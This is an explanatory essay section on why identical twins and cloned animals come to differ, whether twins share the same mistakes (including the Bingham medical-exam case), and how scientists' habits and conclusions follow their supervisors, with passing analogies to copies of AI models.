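Some of the difference between twins is measurement error. Suppose people who take an IQ test twice get scores that correlate at 0.9. Error then makes up a tenth of all the variation. If the twin correlation is 0.75, a quarter of the variation lies within pairs, so error accounts for two fifths of the variation within pairs. For a personality questionnaire with a retest correlation of 0.8 and a twin correlation of 0.5, the fraction is also two fifths.

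The rest of the difference between twins should be real, and measuring them again years later can test this. Errors made on one occasion should not recur, but Plomin reports that non-shared effects on adults' personality and mental health correlate at about 0.5 over five years. So some of what makes twins differ lasts, and some fades or is replaced.

Chance in development may also make identical twins differ. Genes do not specify every connection in a brain, so two brains grown from the same genes will not be wired identically. DNA also changes a little as cells divide, and identical twins differ on average by about five mutations that arose early in development. They differ much more in the chemical marks on DNA that help control how active each gene is. Plomin cites an average correlation of only 0.14 between identical twins' marks across hundreds of thousands of sites, though researchers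 have so far linked individual sites to only small differences in mental health.

People also seek out experiences. A slightly more sociable twin goes to more parties, meets more people and may become more sociable still. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, because the parties are partly a result of the trait they are supposed to explain. Researchers can't hold people's surroundings constant, but they can come close with animals.

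### Forty mice in one enclosure

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 study in which Julia Freund and colleagues kept 40 female mice in a single enclosure for three months, starting when the mice were four weeks old. The mice came from one inbred strain and were almost identical genetically. The enclosure had several levels joined by tubes, and 20 antennas picked up a signal from a tag in each mouse's neck. *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice* (Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2015) describes a matching enclosure of about five square metres.

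The team measured how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure. A mouse that stayed in one corner scored low, even if it ran about all night. The mice became less alike as they aged. Those that had roamed more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning (r = 0.46). The total amount of running was not related to the number of new neurons.

The variance in the mice's roaming grew 22-fold between the first and last of the study's four periods, but this was the variance of a running total. If every mouse had kept its first-period level throughout, the totals would have ended up four times as far apart and their variance would still have grown 16-fold. The mice did not do this, and early differences did not reliably predict how a mouse's roaming would change. If later roaming was unrelated to early roaming, the variance within a single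 period must have at least doubled on average, which is a real increase but much smaller than 22-fold. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a later experiment with 38 mice, in which differences again grew over 12 weeks. Fifteen of the mice kept exploring at a steady level, while another fifteen explored less and less.

Mice that share an enclosure still have slightly different environments, because each one's surroundings include all the other mice. Some may have bullied others or taken the best nests. To rule out such effects, researchers needed an animal that can grow up alone.

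### Fish raised alone

The Amazon molly is an all-female freshwater fish whose young are clones of their mother and need no care from her. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, divided each brood into three groups. Some fish lived alone from the day of birth, some spent their first 7 days with siblings, and some spent their first 28 days with siblings. All the tanks had the same light, temperature and food. At seven weeks, the team put each of 94 fish into an open arena on four days and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

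About 30 per cent of the variation in distance was between fish, and the rest was within the same fish from test to test. The clones were therefore not interchangeable, since a fish's distance on one day helped predict its distance on another. Company made no difference to this. The total variation was also close to what the team had seen in a related species that reproduces sexually, so removing the genetic differences had not made the fish noticeably more uniform.

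Some of the same researchers then asked when the differences begin. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, moved newborn mollies into separate compartments and photographed them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. They obtained complete records for 26 fish. On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Behaviour in the first week predicted behaviour in the tenth, and the differences between fish grew gradually over that period. This suggests that something before birth made the fish differ, though a rough transfer from the mother's tank might have had the same effect.

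A larger experiment has made the first-day result less certain. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 clonal mollies for their first four weeks. Consistent differences between individuals started small and grew. They accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation in swimming speed until after the third week, compared with over 40 per cent throughout the first month in the earlier study. The team thinks that having more mothers (13) let them separate differences between mothers from differences between individual fish. Over the whole period, differences between mothers accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in speed, and individual differences among the young of the same mother for only 6 per cent. For time spent near a shelter, the figures were 2 and 27 per cent.

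The mothers were also clones and had grown up in similar conditions, and their own swimming speed did not predict that of their young. Something else about them mattered, perhaps hormones or the nutrients in their eggs. This seems to conflict with an older result that Plomin uses to argue that conditions before birth have little systematic effect. When researchers split mouse embryos and implanted the halves in the same womb or in different ones, the twins were equally alike. Perhaps the effect of these conditions varies by species and trait. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that in inbred mice, mothers can matter after birth too. Some of what looks like pure chance may therefore come from environmental differences that nobody measured.

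Gallagher and colleagues also tested whether a shared danger would make the clones more alike. About half lived in water carrying the scent of a predatory fish, to which the researchers regularly fed a small molly. The exposed clones swam more slowly on average and stayed nearer to shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the unexposed clones did.

### How a small difference can grow

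The usual explanation for widening differences is feedback, in which an early difference changes what an animal experiences next, and the new experience enlarges the difference. A slightly more active fish finds more food, which gives it the energy to be more active. A mouse that happens to explore a distant corner encounters new things, its brain changes in response, and it explores more.

How far twins diverge depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each year's experience multiplies the difference between two twins by a factor *k*. At k = 1.1 the difference grows to 2.6 times its original size in ten years, and at k = 0.9 it shrinks to about a third. New accidents also add differences every year. Even at k = 1, where there is no feedback, these accumulate and the twins tend to drift apart, so widening differences alone don't prove that feedback is at work.

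Comparing groups with stronger and weaker feedback gives better evidence. In *Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency* (2025), Matthew Zipple and colleagues watched genetically identical mice living in outdoor enclosures. They wanted every animal to start with the same genes and resources, to see whether inequality would develop anyway (WHCP, 2025). Early luck set the males, who compete for resources, on diverging, self-reinforcing paths. The team did not find this process among the females, who mostly do not compete for resources. The result supports the idea that competition turns small accidents into large differences, although male and female mice also differ in other ways.

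### Twins who become more alike

In the best-known direct test, identical twins raised apart became more alike in IQ as they grew older, which is evidence that feedback does not always enlarge differences. Under China's one-child policy, many parents abandoned baby girls, and orphanages sometimes placed twins with different adoptive families. Nancy Segal, who had worked on the Minnesota study, began following such twins in childhood. PsyPost reports that the IQ correlation of 15 identical pairs rose from 0.51 to 0.81 between two tests an average of 4.2 years apart, and the average gap fell from 11.9 points to 7.9.

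With only 15 pairs, both correlations are imprecise. Segal, Niculae and colleagues (2021), in *Reared-apart/reared-together Chinese twins and virtual twins*, give the first a 95 per cent interval of 0.03 to 0.80, and a similar calculation for the second gives about 0.53 to 0.93. The study also included 12 Danish pairs, whose correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.74. They were about 51 years old and took the two tests only 11 months apart, so their genes are unlikely to have become more important in that time. A rise of 0.10 in so small a group probably means little.

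Other evidence supports the Chinese result. Segal also studied "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age raised in the same family. In 43 such pairs, the IQ correlation fell from 0.30 at about age five to 0.11 at about eleven, so the similarity that came from sharing a home was fading. Much larger studies of ordinary twins also find that the heritability of IQ rises during childhood.

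Segal's explanation builds on the Minnesota team's idea that genes lead people towards certain experiences. Parents choose most of a small child's experiences, but children choose more of their own as they grow older. A girl whose parents never bought her puzzles can join a maths club at fourteen and may catch up with a twin whose parents did, as long as both girls' towns offer similar activities.

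The convergence may also have causes other than choice. The Chinese pair with the largest gap, 30 points, took the first test at three and a half. One girl had started preschool before she was two, while her sister did not start school until she was four and a half. By six, when both were in kindergarten, the gap had narrowed to 20 points, mainly because the sister who started later had gained 19. Segal and colleagues point out that extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second test. School, which neither girl had chosen, may also have helped.

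Time apart can therefore enlarge or shrink the differences between genetically identical people, depending largely on who selects their experiences. Twins who choose for themselves from a similar range of options may end up with similar lives. When other people choose for them, the result depends on how similar those choices are. A common curriculum can make twins more alike, while in the study that Petrova describes, the separated pairs whose schooling differed most also had the largest gaps in IQ. Free choice can also lead to divergence. Freund's mice could roam wherever they liked and still grew apart, probably because each mouse's choices reflected its own earlier accidents as well as the genes it shared with the others. AI agents that begin identical could likewise stay similar or grow apart, depending on whether their later tasks come from their shared tendencies, from chance or from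 the people who run them.

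## Whether identical twins make the same mistakes

Twins with equal test scores may still have missed different questions, and this matters when they check each other's work. Suppose twin sisters each get 20 per cent of questions wrong and then compare answers. Where their answers differ, at least one is wrong, so they know to look again. They miss a mistake only if both make it. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 per cent of the questions, and they will catch some of those too because their wrong answers differ. If they always make the same mistakes, their answers will always match and they will miss the full 20 per cent.

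### The Bingham case

In May 2016 Kayla and Kellie Bingham, identical twins at the Medical University of South Carolina, took an eight-hour exam at the end of their second year. According to The Washington Post's *Great minds think alike* (2022), they gave the same answer to 296 of 307 questions, and 54 of those shared answers were wrong. The university accused them of cheating.

Besides the similar answers, the accusation rested on a proctor's report that the sisters were nodding unusually and seemed to be writing messages in the margins of their scratch paper. The university also sent the results to Caveon, a company that analyses test data, which judged that two such similar papers were less likely to arise independently than one person was to win four Powerball lotteries in a row. FITSNews' *MUSC Cheating Scandal* recounts that an honour council found the twins guilty and a dean later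 overturned its decision. Kayla said they had only been nodding at their own screens. Deseret News reports that they sat four or five feet apart and could not see each other.

The twins left medical school and sued. In November 2022 a jury found that the university had defamed them and awarded each of them $750,000. The university then challenged the verdict and the damages.

Nancy Segal, who had worked on the Minnesota study, testified for the sisters. She told the Post that identical twins tend to give "similar wrong answers, because they process information in the same way". Her claim is about errors, but the research she cited in court, the Minnesota team's 1990 study, correlated test scores. Most of the other support for the sisters was also about scores. CBS News' *Identical twin sisters were accused of cheating on a test* reports that they had a history of scoring within a point of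 each other on official exams, including the medical school entrance exam. Another psychologist, Tony Vernon, told the Post that it would have been astonishing if one had failed and the other had scored 90 per cent.

In *Education Issues, Twin Study Summaries, Famous Twin Babies and Famous Twins*, Segal (2005) reasoned the same way about an earlier case, in which a professor accused twin brothers of cheating because both their papers contained the same unusual error. She cited evidence that identical twins have closely matched abilities, and found it easy to see how two of them could make the same mistake. She may be right, but people with equal ability can have different gaps in their knowledge.

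The Binghams' answers give a more direct measure. The sisters gave the same right answer to 242 questions, the same wrong answer to 54, and different answers to 11. If both were wrong on all 11, they were both wrong on 65 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 54 of them, an error agreement of 83 per cent. The figure is higher if one sister was right on some of the 11, and it reaches 100 per cent if one of them was right each time.

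If the sisters had compared papers, they would have found at most 11 of the mistakes either had made and missed at least 83 per cent. When each answer is counted as right or wrong, their errors had a correlation of at least 0.88, which makes the pair equivalent to no more than about 1.06 independent judges.

### How much strangers would agree

Any two students will miss some of the same questions. Each sister missed about a fifth of the questions, so if their errors had been unrelated, they would have missed about 12 of the same ones. But most students miss the hardest questions. Suppose 60 per cent of students missed each of 100 hard questions and nobody missed the rest. Two unrelated students would then miss 36 of the same questions.

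They would often choose the same wrong answer too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that each question had four wrong options, one of which attracted 70 per cent of the students who got it wrong, while the other three attracted 10 per cent each. Two students who both got it wrong would agree 52 per cent of the time. To reach 83 per cent in this way, the tempting option would have to attract about 91 per cent of them on a typical question. That is possible for a few badly written questions but hard to believe of a whole exam. (It does seem to happen with language models: in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, whenever several answers to a question were wrong, they were all the same wrong answer.)

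The Binghams therefore almost certainly agreed more than unrelated students would. Caveon's calculation supports this but is little evidence of whether they cheated. Judging that requires knowing how often identical twins agree this closely when they work honestly, which nobody seems to know. Segal testified that Caveon should have taken into account that they were twins. The jury's verdict settled a defamation claim and did not establish how often honest twins agree this closely.

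Even if every answer was honest, genes would be only one possible cause of the matching answers. The sisters grew up together and had just spent two years on the same medical course. Students who learn from the same lectures and notes will share any mistake in them, and Segal notes that many identical twins study together. The Binghams were therefore more like two copies of a model with nearly the same context than two copies that had worked separately.

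The twins also came to public attention because their answers were so similar. The Los Angeles Times' *Orange County twin expert comes to rescue of former medical students* reports that other families have brought Segal similar cases over the years, but these were selected in the same way, since professors don't report twins for making different mistakes. The case shows how closely two people's mistakes might match, but not how closely they match on average.

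### Twins' answers to single puzzles

No published study appears to have measured whether identical twins raised apart give the same wrong answers. The nearest evidence comes from the Minnesota study, in which twins took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of 60 puzzles solved by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences* analyses the answers of 152 pairs one puzzle at a time. Most researchers reject the paper's main argument, about differences between population groups, but the twin data can be considered separately.

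On average, genetic differences accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in who solved a given puzzle. If separated identical twins share only their genes, their results on a single puzzle should correlate at about 0.2. Segal later reported a correlation of 0.55 for their total scores on the Raven test.

Single puzzles are an unreliable measure because people make lucky guesses and careless slips. When 87 of the twins took the test twice, the correlation between their first and second results on the same puzzle averaged 0.40. Adding up 60 puzzles cancels much of this noise, which is one reason twins' total scores are more alike. By this rough comparison, separated twins' results on a puzzle were about half as similar as the same person's results on two different days.

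Even a correlation of 0.2 could come from twins' similar general ability rather than from shared blind spots. If both twins are poor at puzzles, both will miss the hard ones. Suppose that success on a typical puzzle correlates at 0.5 with general ability, and that the twins' abilities correlate at 0.75. Similar ability would then produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.19, on that puzzle. This is nearly all of the correlation in the Minnesota data, though the true figures for ability may differ from those assumed here.

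These results record only whether each twin solved a puzzle. The Raven test is multiple choice, so the original answer sheets would also show which wrong shape each twin picked. Researchers could compare separated identical twins with unrelated people who had the same total scores. If the twins picked the same wrong shapes more often, they would share something more specific than ability.

### Biases in judgment

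Researchers have studied another kind of mistake in much larger groups of twins. A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction, such as holding on to a losing investment for too long. Henrik Cronqvist and Stephan Siegel linked Sweden's twin registry to financial records from 1999 to 2007, which gave them 15,208 pairs of adult twins who owned shares or share funds. They estimated how much of the variation in each bias goes with genetic differences. The Foster School of Business' *Nature v. Nurture* gives the results:

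| Investor bias | Variation linked to genes |
|---|---|
| Spreading money over too few investments | 46% |
| Chasing past performance | 31% |
| Reluctance to sell at a loss | 30% |
| Buying lottery-like shares | 28% |
| Trading too much | 26% |

Most of the remaining variation was associated with experiences specific to each twin, and little with their shared home. If the home adds nothing and the effects of genes simply add up, identical twins' correlations should roughly match these percentages, at 0.26 to 0.46, and fraternal twins' should be about half as large.

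Surveys and experiments give results of similar size. In *The Behavioral Genetics of Behavioral Anomalies*, Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) surveyed more than 11,000 Swedish twins and found moderate heritability for several biases, including loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), default bias (sticking with the option already in place) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone). The twins' shared home again explained little of the variation.

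Vellani, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation*, tested how people form beliefs about risk. They asked 184 identical and 80 fraternal twin pairs how likely each of 40 unpleasant events, such as robbery or card fraud, was to happen to them. After each answer, they showed the person how often the event happened to similar people, and later they asked for a second estimate. They also tested how well the twins remembered these figures and asked how vividly they could imagine the events. The table compares their correlations with Lee's pooled figures for the IQs of twins raised together.

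| Measure | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| How vividly they imagined the events | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Memory for the figures | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| How bad the events seemed | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| First estimates of risk | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| How far they changed their estimates | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| How well the changes tracked their errors | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The correlations for identical twins are roughly a third to a little over half as large as the one for IQ. At the IQ correlation of 0.84, the average gap between identical twins is 40 per cent of the gap between strangers. At 0.32, the correlation for changed estimates, it is 82 per cent, so identical twins differ almost as much as strangers do in how readily they change their minds. These correlations are also less certain than those for IQ. For changed estimates, the rough 95 per cent interval is 0.18 to 0.44 for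 identical twins and −0.12 to 0.31 for fraternal twins. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that genes affect this habit is weak.

Twins may look less alike in their biases partly because biases are hard to measure. Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, gave Japanese twins, including 376 identical and 143 fraternal pairs, a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In it, people choose first between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

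The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options. By the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who took the certain $1 million should also take the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Many people instead take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Some theories of choice allow for this, so whether it is a mistake is disputed.

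Genes accounted for about a third of the variation in the Japanese twins' answers, and the home they had shared accounted for none. But when 174 of them answered again four months later, the agreement with their earlier answers was only 0.68. The researchers treat the other 0.32 as measurement error. If that is right, genes account for about half of the lasting variation, which is closer to the figures for personality but still well below those for IQ.

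That correction is right for measuring a lasting trait, but less so for judging how well two people can check each other. If someone makes a mistake one month but not the next, their twin has a fair chance of avoiding it that day and pointing it out. This inconsistency makes each person less accurate, but it helps the two catch each other's mistakes.

Experience also changes how far these biases follow genes. Lemos (2014), in *The Genetics of Investment Biases (Digest Summary)*, reports that genes explained noticeably less of the variation among investors who had worked in finance, but that general education made no difference. Twins who discuss their investments can also easily choose the same bad share. Barnea, Cronqvist and Siegel (2010), in *Nature or nurture*, found that twins who were often in touch invested more alike than their genes would predict.

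### Mistakes that nearly everyone makes

A twin correlation leaves out any mistake that everybody makes, so low correlations for biases don't show that identical twins would be good at catching each other's errors.

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* points out that some biases are much more common than others, and that a large majority of people may be loss averse. Suppose 95 per cent of people make a certain error. Two strangers will both make it about 90 per cent of the time. So will twins if their correlation is zero, and even a perfect correlation would raise the figure only to 95 per cent.

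The less common an error is, the more an identical twin's chance of sharing it exceeds a stranger's. In one group of American students that Shikishima and colleagues cite, 44 per cent gave the inconsistent pair of answers to Allais's puzzle. If one student gives that pair, the chance that a random classmate does too is also 44 per cent. If identical twins' answers had a correlation of one third, the chance for the student's twin would be about 63 per cent. Even then, most of the twins' agreement on this puzzle would come from being human, and less from having the same genes.

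### Creative ideas

In a search for new ideas, it matters how often two people think of the same thing. *Genetic and environmental influences on applied creativity* (Velázquez, Segal and Horwitz, 2015) examined creativity in twins raised apart, but as a trait on which some people score higher than others. A creativity score has the same limitation as an exam score. Suppose two sisters each list ten uses for a brick and a judge rates both lists equally inventive. Together they may have anywhere from ten to twenty different ideas. Similarly, the ratings in Vellani's study show that identical twins are moderately alike in how vividly they imagine a robbery, but not whether they imagine the same robbery.

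No twin study seems to have counted shared ideas, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could ask separated twins to list uses for an object, such as a brick, and count how many uses appear on both lists. They would need to do the same with pairs of strangers, since almost everyone thinks of using a brick as a doorstop.

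## What scientists inherit from those who trained them

Two students of one supervisor are usually no more closely related than strangers, so if they think alike, their training may be the reason. Another possible reason is that students and supervisors choose each other. A cautious student may look for a cautious supervisor, in which case the two were alike before any training began.

Students can resemble their supervisors a good deal just because they chose supervisors like themselves. Suppose that half of all students and half of all supervisors are cautious and the rest are bold, that 70 per cent of students join a supervisor of their own type, and that training changes nobody. The correlation between students' and supervisors' caution would then be 0.4, about as high as most of the correlations researchers have found. Copies of an AI model do not choose their training, so only the likeness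 produced by training is a guide to them. Nobody is likely to assign PhD students to supervisors at random, since a bad match can damage a career, so researchers have had to separate the effects of training from those of choice less directly.

### Habits of work

The best evidence that training passes something on concerns willingness to take risks. *Risk in science* (Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, 2026) combined a survey of PhD students and supervisors in the Swedish life sciences with their publication records. Briefly's *PhD students' taste for risk mirrors their supervisors'* reports that 1,223 students at seven universities answered. One question was how likely they were to take on a safe project, which would guarantee a paper in a middling journal, compared with a risky one, which was less likely to succeed but might produce a paper in a leading journal.

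Students whose supervisors took more risks took more risks too, especially if the supervisor mentored them often. The link lasted ten years, even among students who had left the place where they trained and changed topics. Supervisors' risk-taking accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in students' risk-taking.

That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between supervisor and student. Two students of the same supervisor would be less alike than a student and supervisor, because each student resembles the supervisor only in part. If the supervisor's attitude to risk were all that connected them, their correlation would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the average gap between them would be 87 per cent of the gap between two strangers. Identical twins' scores on a personality test have a correlation of about 0.5, so the average gap between twins is 71 per cent of the gap between strangers.

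Shibayama and colleagues tried in two ways to rule out students' choice of supervisor as the explanation for the link. They compared students who were similar in other measured respects but had supervisors with different attitudes to risk, and the link remained. This matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how bold the students were beforehand. The team also studied students whose supervisor was replaced. The longer the first supervisor had stayed, the more closely the student's risk-taking followed that supervisor's and the less it followed the replacement's.

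We would expect this if training matters. If students had only picked supervisors like themselves, the time they spent together should have made no difference. But choice could still explain the result, because students who disagreed with their first supervisor may have asked to leave sooner. Those who stayed longest would then have been most like the supervisor to begin with. Changes of supervisor that students had no say in, such as those caused by a retirement, would be a better test.

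For other habits the evidence is weaker. *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, by Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand, studied 211 pairs of PhD candidates and supervisors at Dutch universities. If the supervisor had made research data public, the odds that the candidate had done so were 4.6 times as high, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 11.4. Candidates' odds of publishing papers that are free to read were about twice as high if the supervisor often did so, but after adjustment for differences between universities the ratio fell to 1.64, which could be due to chance. Some of the apparent influence of supervisors may therefore come from the university where both work. One of the paper's reviewers added that candidates might also influence their supervisors, which is plausible because these practices are fairly new and a student may well take them up first.

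Bad habits show a similar pattern. In *Questionable research practices in student final theses*, Krishna and Peter (2018) surveyed 207 psychology students in Germany who were writing or had recently finished a final thesis. They asked about ways of bending a study towards a desired result. About 15 per cent of those who answered admitted to deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how this would affect a finding, and about as many admitted to changing or adding hypotheses after analysing the data. Students' opinions of such practices correlated with the opinions they attributed to their supervisors, at 0.41 on average. Students who thought their supervisors approved were also more likely to have used these practices.

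Krishna and Peter did not survey the supervisors, however. They accept that students may have projected their own opinions onto their supervisors, and a statistical model in which students' opinions shaped what they thought their supervisors believed also fitted the data. For practices in the design of a study, such as collecting more data until a result became significant, the opinions students attributed to their supervisors predicted what the students had done, but the students' own opinions did not. Few students admitted to these practices, so the finding is shaky, but it would make sense if supervisors had made many of the decisions. A student can go along with a supervisor's practice for a year without adopting it, so only a later follow-up, like the one in Sweden, can show whether a habit lasts.

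### Topics

Young scientists have good reasons to stay close to their adviser's topics. *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* covers 11,289 American biomedical scientists who trained in 5,632 laboratories between 1985 and 2009. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's did better at winning funding early in their careers. The study attributes this to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from papers. It also found some signs that the advantage has limits, because young scientists must show independence and may compete with their advisers.

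Choice may contribute here too, since a student who already shares the adviser's interests is probably better prepared for the work. But the reward is enough to keep a lineage on similar topics, because many scientists will stay close to their adviser's work if doing so brings them money, however training has affected the way they think.

How closely two scientists are related by training only weakly predicts how similar their topics are. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analysed the careers of 18,856 life scientists, most of them in neuroscience, who each had one mentor for the PhD and another for a postdoc, the temporary research post that often follows it. The researchers traced how far back the two mentors shared an ancestor in the family tree of supervisors, and compared the wording of the mentors'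 abstracts. Mentors who were closer in the tree wrote about more similar things, but the correlation between distance and similarity was only −0.19, so distance accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in similarity. The link might be stronger among scientists in general, because the mentors in each pair had attracted the same trainee and were more alike than other pairs at the same distance.

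### Two lineages and one operation

Scientists with the same habits and topics may still reach different conclusions. The most direct attempt to trace scientists' conclusions to their training used research on high-grade gliomas, which are aggressive brain tumours. Doctors have long debated whether patients live longer if the surgeon removes all of the visible tumour. Brian Hirshman, Clark Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, collected 108 American papers on the subject. The university's *Medical Research Influenced by Training 'Genealogy'* reports that 76 found longer survival when the surgeon removed more of the tumour, and 32 concluded that removal did not necessarily help.

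The team then looked into who had trained the papers' authors. As Solheim (2019) explains in *Are other scientific genealogies reporting alternative facts?*, the researchers searched the internet for each author's specialty, and for where and when the author had attended medical school and trained in hospitals. They linked two authors if one had been on staff and the other a trainee at the same institution, in the same discipline and calendar year. Chains of these links made up the lineages.

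The first results, published in 2016, showed that papers from a lineage founded by a neurosurgeon were more likely to support complete removal than papers from other lineages, such as one founded by a radiation oncologist (a doctor who treats cancer with radiation). In 2019 Hirshman, Alattar and colleagues compared the size of the benefit each lineage reported, in *Association between medical academic genealogy and publication outcome*. They pooled the 70 papers that gave enough data and expressed the effect of complete removal on deaths as the logarithm of an odds ratio. Zero means no effect, and a negative number means fewer deaths. The table gives their results for glioblastoma, the deadliest of these tumours, and converts them into percentages.

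| Papers on glioblastoma | Log odds ratio | 95% interval | Odds of death after complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | −0.36 | −0.44 to −0.29 | 30% lower |
| Lineage of mostly neurosurgeons | −0.29 | −0.40 to −0.18 | 25% lower |
| Lineage of mostly radiation oncologists | −0.16 | −0.41 to 0.09 | 15% lower |

The radiation oncologists' interval includes zero, so a reader of their papers alone could not be sure that complete removal helps. Hirshman and colleagues describe the two lineages' estimates as contradictory. In their simulations, a discrepancy like this arose by chance less than 0.6 per cent of the time, and they concluded that lineage contributes to systematic bias in the literature.

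The figures in the table are less dramatic than that. Both lineages' estimates favour complete removal, and the neurosurgeons' interval lies entirely within the radiation oncologists'. If the two sets of papers are independent, a simple comparison suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about 35 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why the simulations gave such a different answer. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. Both lineages also reported less benefit than the glioblastoma papers as a whole, so papers from outside the two lineages must generally have reported more. This fits poorly with the idea that the neurosurgeons' training led them to exaggerate.

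Solheim, a Norwegian neurosurgeon, found the results startling but had several objections. The most serious is that the two lineages mostly wrote at different times. The median publication year was 2012 for the neurosurgeons' papers and 1996 for the radiation oncologists'. Surgical tools, brain scans and treatments after surgery may all have improved in between, and the same team had reported earlier that papers became more favourable to surgery over the years. The analysis does not seem to have adjusted for this. Complete removal may have done more good by 2012, in which case both lineages could have been right about the patients they studied.

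Solheim also complained that this was the fourth paper from one review of 108 articles. Hirshman's team had argued that the agreement between their earlier and later results was strong evidence for the influence of lineage. Solheim replied that publishing repeatedly from the same material does not strengthen the evidence. This is surely right, because any peculiarity of those articles will show up in every analysis of them.

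The links are another weak point, because being in the same department in the same year does not mean that two people worked together. In a large hospital they may hardly have met. A link also required a shared discipline, so the lineages were almost bound to follow medical specialties. Comparing a mostly neurosurgical lineage with a mostly radiation-oncology one therefore can't distinguish what a mentor taught from everything else that neurosurgeons have in common, including their choice of neurosurgery, which probably appeals more to people who already believe in surgery. Comparing several neurosurgical lineages with one another would be a better test of what mentors pass on.

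Different specialties also collect different data. Solheim points out that neurosurgeons who study an operation may record later treatments only crudely, while oncologists who study those treatments may not measure how much of the tumour the surgeon removed. Random errors in recording removal would usually make its effect look smaller, so even an oncologist with no prejudice against surgery could find a weak effect.

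Chen said in 2016 that a researcher's mentor and training strongly influence what the researcher publishes over a whole career. The brain tumour papers do not establish this, because although authors from different specialties and periods reported somewhat different results, how much their mentors contributed to the differences is unknown. Academic lineage also does not seem to have changed the overall conclusion. UC San Diego reports that removing more of the tumour was still associated with longer survival after the team corrected for lineage.

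Like a twin correlation, a comparison of lineages does not reveal mistakes that everyone makes. Small tumours that are easy to reach are easier to remove completely, and patients with such tumours may live longer anyway. If most of the papers did not fully allow for this, neurosurgeons and oncologists would both overestimate the benefit of complete removal.

### Specialists and their own treatments

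Solheim later looked for a similar pattern in the treatment of another brain tumour, the grade 2 meningioma, which is more dangerous than a benign tumour but less so than a fully malignant one. Strand and Solheim (2021), in *The impact of authors' medical specialty on publication patterns and published results*, reviewed 37 studies of whether patients should have radiotherapy after a surgeon has removed the whole tumour. They sorted the studies by the specialty of the last author, who usually leads the research group.

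| Last author | Favoured radiotherapy | Did not favour it | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncologist | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Neurosurgeon | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The pattern also fits the glioma papers, in which neurosurgeons reported more benefit from surgery than radiation oncologists did. In each case, specialists tended to favour the treatment they provide.

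The objection about dates may apply here too, because Strand and Solheim did not compare when the studies appeared. They did find that studies on both sides had followed patients for similar lengths of time and had typically enrolled them over about 12 years. The studies in favour of radiotherapy were smaller, with a median of 64 patients against 133, though that difference might be due to chance. They suggest several possible causes for the pattern, including how doctors decide that a tumour has started to grow again and doctors' tendency to see what they expect when reviewing their own practice.

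Strand and Solheim call their finding a possible "genealogy bias". This stretches the term, since they recorded the authors' specialties but had no data on their mentors. Their evidence that conclusions are linked to specialty is stronger than Hirshman's evidence that they are linked to lineage, but it cannot show whether training caused the link. Doctors who already trust radiation may choose to become radiation oncologists, and radiation oncologists may see different patients than other specialists do.

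Almost all of the 37 studies looked back at patients already treated, and none was a randomised trial. A trial that opened in 2015 was meant to help settle the matter by randomly assigning 190 patients to early radiotherapy or observation. It had trouble recruiting them, and neurosurgeons outside the trial advised patients not to take part. A shared conviction can thus delay the experiment that might prove it wrong, as well as influence how people read the existing evidence.

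In both tumour disputes, the two specialties may have reached different conclusions because they had different data. In many-analyst studies, many teams separately analyse the same data, so differences in their conclusions can't be explained that way.

### Mentors who differ

Few scientists learn everything from one person. In the careers that Liénard and colleagues analysed, trainees were more likely to stay in research if their two mentors worked on different topics, provided that the trainees' own papers resembled the work of both. The team counted trainees as staying if they later trained at least one student or postdoc, and about 40 per cent did.

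The trainees' choice of mentor could explain this result. Successful trainees might have moved on to a postdoctoral mentor who was more successful than their first, or into a more thriving subfield. The team tested both possibilities, and neither kind of move predicted who stayed. But these tests did not account for ability. A strong candidate will find it easier to get a post in an unfamiliar field and might have done well anywhere.

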